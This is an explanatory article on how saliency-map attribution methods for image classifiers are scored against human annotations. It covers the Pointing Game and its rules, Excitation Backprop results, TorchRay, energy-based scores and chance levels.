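# Judging saliency maps against annotated labels and object locations: the Pointing Game, DiFull and DiPart

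## Saliency maps and the lack of an answer to check them against

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an array that scores each pixel or region of an input for its importance to one output of a machine-learning model. Laid over an image as a heatmap, it should show an engineer whether a network that output "cow" responded to the animal or to the pasture behind it. The many procedures for making such maps, called attribution methods, can produce quite different maps for the same model and image. Picking the best method would be easy with a list of the pixels the model really used, but no such list exists for an ordinary trained network. A family of benchmarks therefore builds a substitute for the list from annotations, which are the class labels, boxes and outlines that people have added to large numbers of photographs to train and test vision systems. Papers often call this substitute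 "ground truth", but "reference attribution" is a more neutral name, since whether it deserves to count as the truth depends on how the benchmark builds it.

### From pixels to a logit

Most networks tested in these benchmarks are convolutional. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard layer, which slides a set of learned filters over the previous layer's output, sets negative responses to zero (ReLU) and often keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. The stack of these layers, called the backbone, ends in a set of feature maps, each a coarse grid whose values are high where a particular pattern occurs in the image. Each value depends on a limited patch of the input, called its receptive field, which grows with depth.

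In a common design, a pooling step then averages each feature map over all its positions, and a classification head forms a weighted sum of those averages for each class. This sum is the logit, the raw score of the class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, write it as

$$S^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

where $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ is the number of positions and $w_k^c$ is the weight of feature map $k$ for class $c$. Averaging and weighting are both linear, so their order makes no difference: the head can score every position separately and the pooling step can average the scores afterwards. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, treat classifiers in this way, and their test DiFull depends on it, because it gives each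 region of an image a head that pools over that region's positions alone.

A function called softmax usually turns the logits into probabilities. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the logit because a class's probability can also rise when other classes' scores fall.

Each saliency map belongs to one such output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution method as one that takes a model and an input with $d$ features and returns $d$ numbers, each measuring how much a feature contributed to the prediction. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" logit and the "dog" logit should therefore each have their own map.

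### The attribution methods

The plain gradient is the oldest of the methods that recur in these benchmarks. Simonyan and colleagues compute the derivative of the logit with respect to every input value, then score each pixel by the largest absolute value across its colour channels. A pixel scores high if a tiny change to it would change the logit a lot.

Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if that input were set to zero.

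Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, typically a black image, to the actual input $x$:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The resulting scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. A network with a single input shows why the integral is useful. Let $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 but the derivative is zero, so the gradient and Input×Gradient both give the input a score of 0. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of 0, gives it a score of 1.

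Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and redistributes it backward through the network one layer at a time. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the basic rule, in which each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Other rules satisfy the same constraints. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that, for networks with piecewise linear activations, the basic rule reduces to Input×Gradient if the calculation includes the bias terms and omits the small constant that prevents division by zero.

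Grad-CAM works on the feature maps instead of the pixels. For class $c$ it averages the gradient of the logit $y^c$ over each feature map to get a weight for that map, then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In the simple pooled classifier above, $\alpha_k^c$ equals the head's weight $w_k^c$ up to a constant factor. The map has the same resolution as the feature maps, which is 14 by 14 in the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and software enlarges it to the size of the image. Grad-CAM usually starts from the last convolutional layer, so it usually explains only how the logit depends on that layer's feature maps, not how the network computes them from the image. Rao and colleagues consider this a much easier task than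 explaining the whole network, and therefore a source of unfair comparisons between methods.

The remaining two methods need no access to the inside of the model. Occlusion covers part of the image and records what happens to the output. When Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made "tennis ball" the most probable class. RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiplies the image by many random masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, runs the model on every masked copy and averages the masks, weighting each by the score $f$ that its copy received:

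$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M] \, N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_n) \, M_n(\lambda)$$

A pixel $\lambda$ scores highly if the model tends to give the class a high score when that pixel is visible.

### Why knowing the model is not enough

The disagreements would remain even if somebody understood the network completely. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function about which everything is known, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, the smaller value, which determines the minimum. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change from baseline to actual value, gives each input one half. Occlusion also scores the two inputs equally, since setting either to zero reduces the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between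 Integrated Gradients and Shapley-Shubik here "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what further fact about the function could settle it.

Wang and colleagues describe the general problem as having $d$ unknown scores but only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many score vectors fit. Axioms such as completeness narrow the choice, but Wang and colleagues warn that a method can satisfy them and still produce useless explanations.

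The dispute over how to divide credit among inputs does not arise when the output does not depend on an input at all. That input should get zero. Sundararajan and colleagues list this weak requirement among their axioms. It also gives a benchmark a firm criterion to test, provided that its designers can find or make such inputs.

### What annotators mark

Annotations come in three levels of detail. A class label names something in the image without giving its position. A bounding box is an upright rectangle around an object, and it usually includes some background at the corners. A mask marks the pixels that belong to the object.

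Most of the annotated images come from four datasets, including PASCAL VOC 2007, COCO and ImageNet. PASCAL VOC 2007 contains 9,963 images with boxes around objects of twenty classes, and masks for some of the images. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes a dataset of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes, with a separate mask for each of 2.5 million objects. Most of the tested classifiers were trained on ImageNet. In its classification task, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), each image has one label from a list of 1,000 categories. The localization task adds a box around every instance of that category, but other objects are not marked.

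ImageNet-S adds masks to part of ImageNet. Gao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation*, had annotators trace objects in about 40,000 validation and test images and about 9,000 training images, using some 400 to 500 contour points per image. Making the masks took a lot of judgement. The team dropped categories such as "bookshop", which have no object to trace, and kept 919. They marked parts that were hard to distinguish as "ignore". They started from labels that an earlier team had corrected, but still found 296 mislabelled images and 942 with missing labels. About 9 percent of their validation images contain more than one of the categories, so a single label for each of those images is incomplete.

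Benchmarks do not always use all the detail in their annotations. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, using images from ImageNet-S. For one of their two localization tests, they reduced each mask to the smallest box around it.

### Localization, faithfulness and plausibility

Even careful annotators record only where an object is, whereas a correct saliency map would show what the model's output depends on. Training a classifier doesn't force the two to match, because the network can improve its accuracy by using any pattern that correlates with the label.

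A saliency map can be judged on localization, faithfulness or plausibility. Localization is how well the map agrees with a marked region. Faithfulness is how well it agrees with what the model's output depends on, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what people expect the evidence to be.

Petsiuk and colleagues raise the possibility that a classifier could learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. Suppose such a classifier is tested on a photograph of a cow in a field, and annotators have drawn a box around the cow. A saliency map that highlights the cow has good localization and looks plausible, but it is unfaithful. A map that highlights the grass outside the box is faithful, but it scores badly on localization and looks like a mistake. A map that highlights only the grass in one corner of the box scores well on localization, although nobody would find it plausible. If the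 classifier were replaced with one that does respond to the cow, the first map would become faithful, but its localization score would stay the same because the score only compares the map with the box.

A low score could therefore mean that the method has misdescribed the model, or that it has correctly described a model that uses something unexpected. A high score is also ambiguous, though people are less inclined to question it. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated faults in the model from faults in the method, so they turned to axioms.

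Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue against using human-provided labels for the right answer, because these labels reflect what people think the model should do, and an explanation must also account for wrong predictions. The worst case they describe is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

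The objection holds when a box is treated as a record of the model's evidence. It is weaker when the experimenter has made the marked region and the model's evidence coincide, because the annotation is then based on the experiment's design rather than on someone's opinion of what the model should do.

Saliency maps can also be tested without annotations, by changing the pixels a map ranks highest and measuring how the model's output changes. Selvaraju and colleagues did something similar when they used occlusion maps as their reference for faithfulness. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.254 with occlusion, against 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient. Both figures are low, and occlusion is itself an attribution method, one that splits the credit for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ differently from Integrated Gradients. Petsiuk and colleagues, who favour tests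 that alter the image, note that the alteration can itself mislead a classifier, which may report a balloon when an oval piece of a photograph is pasted onto a blank canvas.

### Where a reference can come from

Benchmark designers who stay with annotations have three ways of getting a reference attribution, and they differ in how much they control.

The easiest way to get a reference is to use human annotations. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the Pointing Game, which counts a hit when the highest point of the map lies on the annotated object. This test works with any trained classifier and any photograph that has a box or mask, but it doesn't show whether the classifier used the object.

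Another way to get a reference is to construct the input or the network so that we know where the evidence should be. When several images of different classes are joined into a grid, the class labels determine which cell should hold the evidence for each logit, so no one has to draw a box. The grid alone does not stop one cell from affecting another cell's logit, for example when two cells show similar dogs. DiFull cuts those connections, so pixels in the other cells cannot influence the logit, and any credit they receive is an error. It does not establish which pixels mattered within the connected cell.

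The designer can also alter the training data so that a model has to learn from a known feature. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes reassigning the labels of training images, which weakens the link between the labels and the original content, and then adding a mark, such as a watermark, that predicts the new labels. A model trained on these images can reach high accuracy only by relying on the mark, and the experimenter knows exactly which pixels the mark changed.

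## The Pointing Game: does the map peak on the labelled object?

Jianming Zhang and colleagues introduced the Pointing Game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* to compare attribution methods on crowded photographs, where a good map for "dog" should highlight the dog and not the person holding its lead. Researchers still use it ten years later, partly because it is easy to set up.

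### Hits, misses and the average over classes

In each round, the experimenter takes a photograph and a class that annotators have marked in it, such as "sheep". The attribution method produces a map for the classifier's "sheep" output, and the experimenter finds the map's maximum. The round is a hit if the maximum lies on any of the annotated sheep, and a miss if it lies elsewhere, such as on the sheepdog or the grass. Each annotated class gets its own round and its own map, so the dog is tested separately. On the 40,137 images of COCO's validation set, this took about 116,000 maps, nearly three per image.

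The score is an average over classes. If class $c$ has $H_c$ hits and $M_c$ misses, and there are $C$ classes, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_c = \frac{H_c}{H_c + M_c}, \qquad \mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathrm{Acc}_c$$

Suppose a dataset has only two classes, and a method gets 90 hits in 100 rounds for "person" and 5 hits in 10 rounds for "sheep". The class accuracies are 90% and 50%, so the score is their average, 70%. Pooling all the rounds would give 95 hits out of 110, or 86%, which mostly reflects the accuracy on people. But averaging over classes makes the score noisier when some classes are rare, because one more hit on a sheep would raise it by 5 points, and one more hit on a person by only half a point.

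Later descriptions of the game differ on whether to average over categories. The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) includes this step, whereas *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) gives only the ratio of hits to all rounds. Scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even if both used the same photographs.

### The choices behind the rules

Zhang and colleagues used the true labels as cues, whether or not the classifier had recognised the object. They wanted to compare maps without also grading the classifier's predictions. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, instead used the class that the network predicted and discarded images in which that class had no annotated box. This left 1,401 of the 1,500 images they had taken from PASCAL VOC 2012, and it means that their version of the game leaves out many of the classifier's mistakes.

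The 2016 experiments used boxes for the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007 (VOC07) and masks for COCO, so a peak on the grass in the corner of a sheep's box counts as a hit on VOC07 but would usually be a miss on COCO.

Before checking the point, the team expanded every annotated region by 15 pixels to be fairer to coarse maps, especially those of CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that weights the last feature maps by the classification head's weights. The team had resized the shorter side of each image to 224 pixels, and a CAM map had only 7 cells along that side, so each cell covered 32 pixels. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explain that enlarging such a map by bilinear interpolation always puts the maximum at the centre of a cell. A narrow object can lie between two centres, and then no weighting of the feature maps can produce a hit. They estimate that an object has to cover about four cells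 to be reasonably safe from this. Their experiments support the idea that resolution matters most for small objects, since adding a finer layer to their maps raised accuracy by 21 points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

A margin of 15 pixels is slightly less than half of a 32-pixel cell, so it turns many of these near misses into hits. It also makes small objects much easier for every method to hit. A square object 10 pixels wide covers 100 pixels, but the region within 15 pixels of it covers about 1,400. For a square object 100 pixels wide, the margin increases the target area by only about two thirds.

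Large objects cause a different problem, because a map can peak almost anywhere and still hit an object that fills the photograph. The team therefore also reported a score on a difficult subset. An image belongs to this subset for a given class if that class's boxes or masks cover less than a quarter of the image in total and at least one other class is present. A photograph filled mostly by sheep can be in the subset for "dog" but not for "sheep".

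The team also scored a baseline that ignores the network and always points at the centre of the image. It got 69.5% on VOC07, presumably because people tend to put their subject in the middle of a photograph, and 42.6% on the difficult subset. On COCO it got 27.7% and 19.4%. These figures are a more useful starting point than zero for judging a method's score. (Scores that use the whole map need a different baseline.)

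Finally, the experimenter has to decide where in the network to compute the map. For their own method, Zhang and colleagues picked an intermediate layer of each network using held-out images rather than test-set scores. For three methods that produce pixel-level maps, they blurred the maps first, which slightly improved the scores. Such maps tend to be sparse and noisy, and a single stray pixel can determine whether the peak lands on the object.

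The choice of layer can affect the score more than the choice of method. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) computed maps at different depths of a ResNet-50 and scored them on VOC07. Grad-CAM reached 90.3% at the last convolutional layer but scored below the centre baseline at most other layers. They attribute this to Grad-CAM's averaged gradient, which gives every position the same set of weights. If the feature maps at an earlier layer respond to both cats and dogs, the weighted sum cannot separate the two.

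### Excitation Backprop

The method that Zhang and colleagues wanted to test was their own, Excitation Backprop. It places a probability of 1 on the output for the chosen class and passes it back through the network. Each neuron $i$ divides its probability among the neurons that feed into it, and the share of neuron $j$ is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{a_j \, w_{ji}^{+}}{\sum_k a_k \, w_{ki}^{+}}$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{ji}^{+}$ is the weight of its connection to $i$, or zero if that weight is negative. A neuron that feeds several others collects a share from each of them. The calculation stops at the chosen layer, and adding up the probabilities of all feature maps at each position gives the saliency map. Rebuffi and colleagues note that one variant of LRP uses the same rule.

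Because the rule leaves out negative weights, it ignores evidence against the class, and its maps are often not specific to one object. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the "elephant" map also highlighted the zebra. To address this, the team made a contrastive version that adds an imaginary "not elephant" output, with the same weights as the "elephant" output but opposite signs. It then subtracts the "not elephant" map from the "elephant" map.

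As an invented example, suppose the "elephant" signal gives 0.5 to a neuron that responds to the trunk and 0.5 to one that responds to the zebra's legs. The "not elephant" signal gives 0.6 to the legs neuron and 0.4 to a neuron that responds to stripes. In the plain map, the trunk and the legs are tied. Subtracting the second signal from the first leaves the trunk at 0.5 and makes the legs and stripes negative. The method then sets negative values to zero, so only the trunk remains.

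Rebuffi and colleagues later measured how much each method's maps depend on the class. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they compared the map for the class the network VGG16 ranked most probable with the map for the least probable class. With plain Excitation Backprop the two maps were nearly identical, with a correlation close to 1 at every layer. The contrastive version had the correlation closest to zero. This matters in the Pointing Game because a method that produces the same map for every class always points at the same place, so it cannot hit two objects that lie apart in one photograph.

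### What the 2016 experiments found

The team took three networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, and retrained only the output layer of each to recognise the classes of VOC07 or COCO. Accuracy was generally highest with GoogleNet. Its results, in percent, were as follows:

| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
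| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Deconvolution is a relative of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

The contrastive version came first in every column, and it also led with the other two networks. It beat the second-best method by about 4 points on all of VOC07, but by more than 10 points on each difficult subset, where a method has to distinguish between objects. On COCO it was best for 69 of the 80 classes, and it did especially well on small objects such as remote controls, ties and baseball bats.

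Much of this advantage seems to come from the subtraction. Applying the same idea to deconvolution raised its score on the difficult part of VOC07 from 49.4% to 67.7%. The subtraction changed nothing for CAM, because the map for the imaginary output is the original map with its signs reversed, so subtracting it leaves the maximum in the same place.

Only LRP scored below the centre baseline, and only on VOC07 with CNN-S, the oldest type of network in the comparison (68.1% against 69.5%). The centre baseline benefits from people's tendency to centre the subject of a photograph. On COCO, where that helps less, LRP with CNN-S scored 32.5% against the baseline's 27.7%. The VOC07 result is therefore better evidence that 68% can be a weak score on that dataset than that these LRP maps were less informative than no map at all.

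The scores also depend on the network. On VOC07 the contrastive method got 78.7% with CNN-S, 80.0% with VGG16 and 85.1% with GoogleNet. Using true labels as cues prevents a wrong prediction from counting directly as a miss, but the score still reflects the quality of the network's learned features as well as the quality of the map. If a network responds only vaguely to sheep, any method will have difficulty locating them.

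In one of the team's examples of failure, the map for "sink" concentrated on the tap in the photograph. They suggested that the network had confused the two because taps and sinks often appear together. If so, the map may have correctly shown what the network relied on, but a peak on the tap still counts as a miss if it falls outside the annotated sink.

### Pointing at an object and drawing a box around it

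Zhang and colleagues claimed only that the game measures "spatial selectiveness", and said that a method can do well without highlighting the whole object. They also ran an experiment in which highlighting the whole object did matter, and their two methods ranked in the opposite order.

This second test used about 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each with a label for its dominant object. The team kept the pixels whose score exceeded a multiple of the map's average and drew the tightest box around them. They chose the multiple separately for each method, using held-out images. A box counted as an error if the area it shared with the annotated box was less than half the total area the two boxes covered.

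Plain Excitation Backprop had the lowest error rate of the seven methods, at 38.7%. The contrastive version's was 57.0%, and only LRP's was higher, at 57.8%. The gradient, which had scored below the contrastive version in every Pointing Game comparison, had an error rate of 41.6%.

The team's explanation is that the contrastive map usually covers only the most distinctive part of an object. If it highlights an elephant's head, for example, the box around the head might fill a quarter of the box around the whole animal. The peak is on the elephant, so it counts as a hit in the Pointing Game. But the two boxes have an overlap score of only 0.25, so the same map counts as an error in the box test. Both results are reasonable, so someone choosing a method by its "localization" score would need to know which test the score comes from.

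The network may well have relied mainly on the head. If so, the contrastive map describes the model better than a map that covers the whole animal, yet the box test scores it lower. The Pointing Game avoids this mistake, because a peak on the head counts as a hit. Even so, Petsiuk and colleagues, who used the game to test RISE, stressed that good pointing accuracy may not correlate with the causal processes in a network. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) goes further and presents the game as a test of plausibility, which seems right for an ordinary photograph and an ordinary classifier.

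### TorchRay and maps without a peak

For a few years, researchers who compared a new method with older ones copied some scores from earlier papers. Petsiuk and colleagues, for example, used the networks from 2016 and listed the published results beside their own. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, made such comparisons easier by releasing TorchRay, a library with ready-made versions of the main attribution methods and of the game itself. They also converted the 2016 networks to PyTorch, the framework TorchRay uses. Rebuffi and colleagues and *Sparks of Explainability* used TorchRay for their comparisons.

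According to Facebook's *Benchmarking*, the library's documentation, a point $(u,v)$ hits an annotated region $\Omega$ if

$$\min_{(u',v') \in \Omega} \lVert (u,v) - (u',v') \rVert \le \tau$$

with a default tolerance $\tau$ of 15 pixels. The source code, Facebook's *pointing game*, keeps separate counts of hits and misses for each class and averages the class accuracies at the end, as in 2016. It also stores a list of which combinations of image and class belong to the difficult subset. Confusingly, PASCAL's annotators had already marked some individual objects as "difficult", and this is a separate label. TorchRay skips a round if all the boxes of the class in question have it.

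The new code reproduced most of the old results closely. On VOC07 with VGG16, the contrastive method scored 79.9%, against 80.0% in 2016, and the gradient scored 76.3%, against 76.0%. Deconvolution scored 67.5%, which is below the centre baseline, against 75.5% in 2016, but the 2016 team had used an improved version of deconvolution from a later paper. Guided Backpropagation, which comes from that same paper and has a separate entry in TorchRay, scored 75.9%.

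Fong and colleagues also added newer methods and a newer network, ResNet-50. The table gives some of their results on the full test sets, in percent:

| Method | VOC07, VGG16 | VOC07, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
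| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Three different methods come first in the four columns. Contrastive Excitation Backprop is well behind the newer methods on VOC07 with VGG16, but it leads on both datasets with ResNet-50. The gradient's rank also depends on the layer where it is computed. When Rebuffi and colleagues used the best intermediate layer of VGG16, the gradient reached 86.6% on VOC07, the same as Grad-CAM in this table. It is therefore hard to name a best method from these results without specifying the network, the layer and the dataset.

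Extremal perturbations, the method in the last row of the table, required a change to the procedure. This method, which Fong and colleagues were proposing, searches for the part of the image that best preserves the class score when the rest is blurred. The experimenter fixes the size of this part in advance, for example at 5% of the image. The result is a nearly binary mask, with values close to 1 for the pixels it keeps and close to 0 for the others. Such a mask has no single highest point, so the Pointing Game can't score it directly.

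To get a peak, the team ran the method four times on each VOC07 image and class, with mask areas of 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20%. For COCO, where objects are smaller, they used 1.8%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%. They then summed the four masks, so a pixel kept by all four gets a total of about 4 and a pixel kept only by the largest gets about 1. Many pixels may still share the top value, so the team blurred the sum with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was 9% of the image's shorter side. The maximum of the blurred map then tends to lie well inside the region where the masks overlap.

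This is a sensible way to turn masks into a point, but it makes the score depend on the choice of areas and the amount of blurring as well as on the method. The blur could also move the peak off an object with an awkward shape, such as a thin ring. TorchRay's documentation describes the way of getting the point as "method-dependent".

Other methods have a milder form of the same problem. They give one score to a whole patch of the image, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for the maximum, and the result depends on how ties are handled. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes the rule in Quantus, another software library, which counts a hit if any tied pixel lies on the object. Under this rule, a patch that barely overlaps the object counts as a hit. When the experimenters instead calculated the expected hit rate for one pixel drawn at random from the tied ones, LIME and KernelSHAP,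 two popular methods that score patches, lost most of their advantage.

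## Scoring the whole map: energy, chance levels, boxes and masks

The Pointing Game uses one pixel of a map that may have 50,000, so two maps with the same peak get the same result, even if they differ everywhere else. The result can also flip when the map barely changes. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrates this with a sparse linear classifier of digits. A small change to the model moved the peak to the top left corner. Accuracy did not change and the maps looked the same to a person, but the Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%.

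A method can also point well while most of its map lies off the object. *G-CAME* (2023) compares two methods for object detectors, which are networks that draw a box around each object and name it. D-RISE's peaks fell in the right box 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of its total attribution did. For G-CAME, the paper's own method, the figures were 98% and more than 65%.

### The energy score

The energy score is the share of a map's total attribution that lies inside the reference region. If pixel $i$ has the score $m_i \ge 0$ and the region is $\Omega$, then

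$$E = \frac{\sum_{i \in \Omega} m_i}{\sum_{i} m_i}$$

In an invented example, a photograph has 100 equal cells, 10 of which show a sheep. A map gives 12 units to the cell with the sheep's head, 2 to each of the other nine sheep cells, 1 to each of 70 grass cells and 0 to the remaining 20. The peak is on the head, so the map scores a hit. But the sheep cells hold 12 + 18 = 30 of the map's 100 units, so the energy score is 30%. If one grass cell rises from 1 to 13, the hit becomes a miss, while the energy score falls only to 27%.

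Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced this score in *Score-CAM* as the "energy-based pointing game", although it uses the whole map rather than a single point. *SS-CAM* (2020) describes how to compute it: set every pixel in the annotated box to 1 and every other pixel to 0, multiply by the map, add up the result and divide by the map's total. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which presents a benchmark of questions about computer-generated scenes, calls the same ratio Relevance Mass Accuracy. The Quantus library calls it Attribution Localization. *Playing the network backward* credits that metric to Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020), who used it with boxes to compare LRP rules.

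Apart from the choice between boxes and masks, implementations differ mainly in how they handle negative values. Grad-CAM maps have none, but Input×Gradient and some forms of LRP can give negative scores to pixels that count against the class. Suppose the scores on the sheep are +6 and −2, and those on the grass are +3 and −3. If we keep the signs, the sheep has 4 units out of a total of 4, or 100%. With absolute values it has 8 out of 14, or 57%, and with positive values alone it has 6 out of 9, or 67%. The signed version can exceed 100%. If the −3 were −5, the sheep would have 4 units out of a total of 2, or 200%.

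Nishankar and colleagues use absolute values, as does *Playing the network backward*. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) also takes its scores from Quantus but turns off the absolute-value step. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) adds a separate measure of sign balance, the positive attribution inside the box divided by the total absolute attribution there. Absolute values make sense if we want to know which pixels mattered in either direction. But they also give a method credit for placing evidence against "sheep" on the sheep, which is odd if we want to know where the evidence for "sheep" is.

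Rescaling a map can also change its energy score. Multiplying every value by the same number has no effect, but subtracting a constant does. A map that gives 1 to an object covering 18% of the image and 0.5 to everything else has an energy score of 31%. Min-max scaling, which Nishankar and colleagues apply to all their maps, first subtracts the lowest value, which raises the score to 100%. Squaring the values in the sheep example raises the score from 30% to 72% without moving the peak or changing the order of the cells. Energy scores therefore depend partly on the scale a method uses to express importance.

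### Ranks, thresholds and overlap

A few extreme pixels can also dominate the sum. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) rejected the energy score for this reason, after the plain gradient scored best on ResNet-50. The paper instead takes the $n$ highest pixels, where $n$ is the number of pixels in the box, and calculates what share of them lies in the box. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark includes the same kind of measure, called Relevance Rank Accuracy. In the sheep example, $n$ is 10 and the ten highest cells are exactly the sheep's cells, so a map with an energy score of 30% gets a rank score of 100%. *Playing the network backward* uses a variant that always takes the top 1,000 pixels, so even a perfect map of a 400-pixel object cannot score more than 40%.

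Other tests apply a threshold. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, counted every pixel above a cutoff as a separate hit or miss, following an earlier team that had found the original Pointing Game too forgiving. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, did best when the cutoff kept less than 67% of the pixels with positive scores, and Iwana and colleagues' own version of LRP did best when it kept more. The 2024 review by Wang and colleagues describes a stricter variant, in which a map scores a hit only if the pixels that hold the top $p$ percent of the energy lie inside the box. The experimenter repeats the test for many values of $p$ and reports the area under the resulting curve.

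The overlap score in the 2016 box test is usually called intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021) computes it between an annotated box and the part of the map above a threshold. A common threshold for drawing boxes from saliency maps is 20% of the maximum, which is 2.4 units on the sheep map. Only the head cell is above it, because the other sheep cells have 2 units each, so the IoU with the sheep is 1 cell out of 10. The same map gets a hit in the Pointing Game, 30% for energy, 100% for ranks and 10% for overlap.

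### Chance levels

None of these percentages means much until we know what an uninformative map would score. A random point in an image of $N$ pixels lands in a region of $|\Omega|$ pixels with probability

$$P(\text{hit}) = \frac{|\Omega|}{N}$$

which is the region's share of the image. The energy score has the same chance level. A uniform map has exactly this share of its total inside the region. If we shuffle the pixels of any other non-negative map, each position can expect $1/N$ of the total, so the region can again expect $|\Omega|/N$. For a whole dataset, the chance level is the average of the regions' shares.

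A box of 40 by 40 pixels covers 3.2% of an image of 224 by 224. The Pointing Game's tolerance of 15 pixels on each side turns it into a target of 70 by 70 pixels, or 9.8% of the image, so a lucky hit becomes three times as likely. (TorchRay's distance rule rounds off the corners of the target, which brings the figure down to 9.4%.)

*Shap-CAM* (2022) reports energy scores on the VGG-16 network of 39.95% for Grad-CAM, 40.16% for Grad-CAM++, 40.10% for Score-CAM and 40.45% for Shap-CAM. If the boxes covered 40% of the image on average, a blank grey map would score about the same. All four methods build their maps as weighted sums of a network's feature maps, which may be why their scores are within half a point of each other. These scores are weak evidence for the paper's claim that Shap-CAM's maps contain less noise.

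One way to limit the problem is to leave out large objects. *Restricting the Flow* uses only the 11,849 ImageNet validation images whose boxes cover less than 33% of the image. An older solution corrects for the area directly. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) divides the average positive relevance of the pixels outside the box by the average inside it. If the box covers a share $a$ of the image and the energy score for positive relevance is $E$, this ratio is

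$$\mu = \frac{(1-E)/(1-a)}{E/a}$$

A uniform map gets $\mu = 1$ whatever the size of the box. The sheep map gets 0.26, so an average grass cell has about a quarter of the attribution of an average sheep cell. The 2015 paper uses the ratio to measure how much a classifier relies on context and does not treat a high value as a fault in the map.

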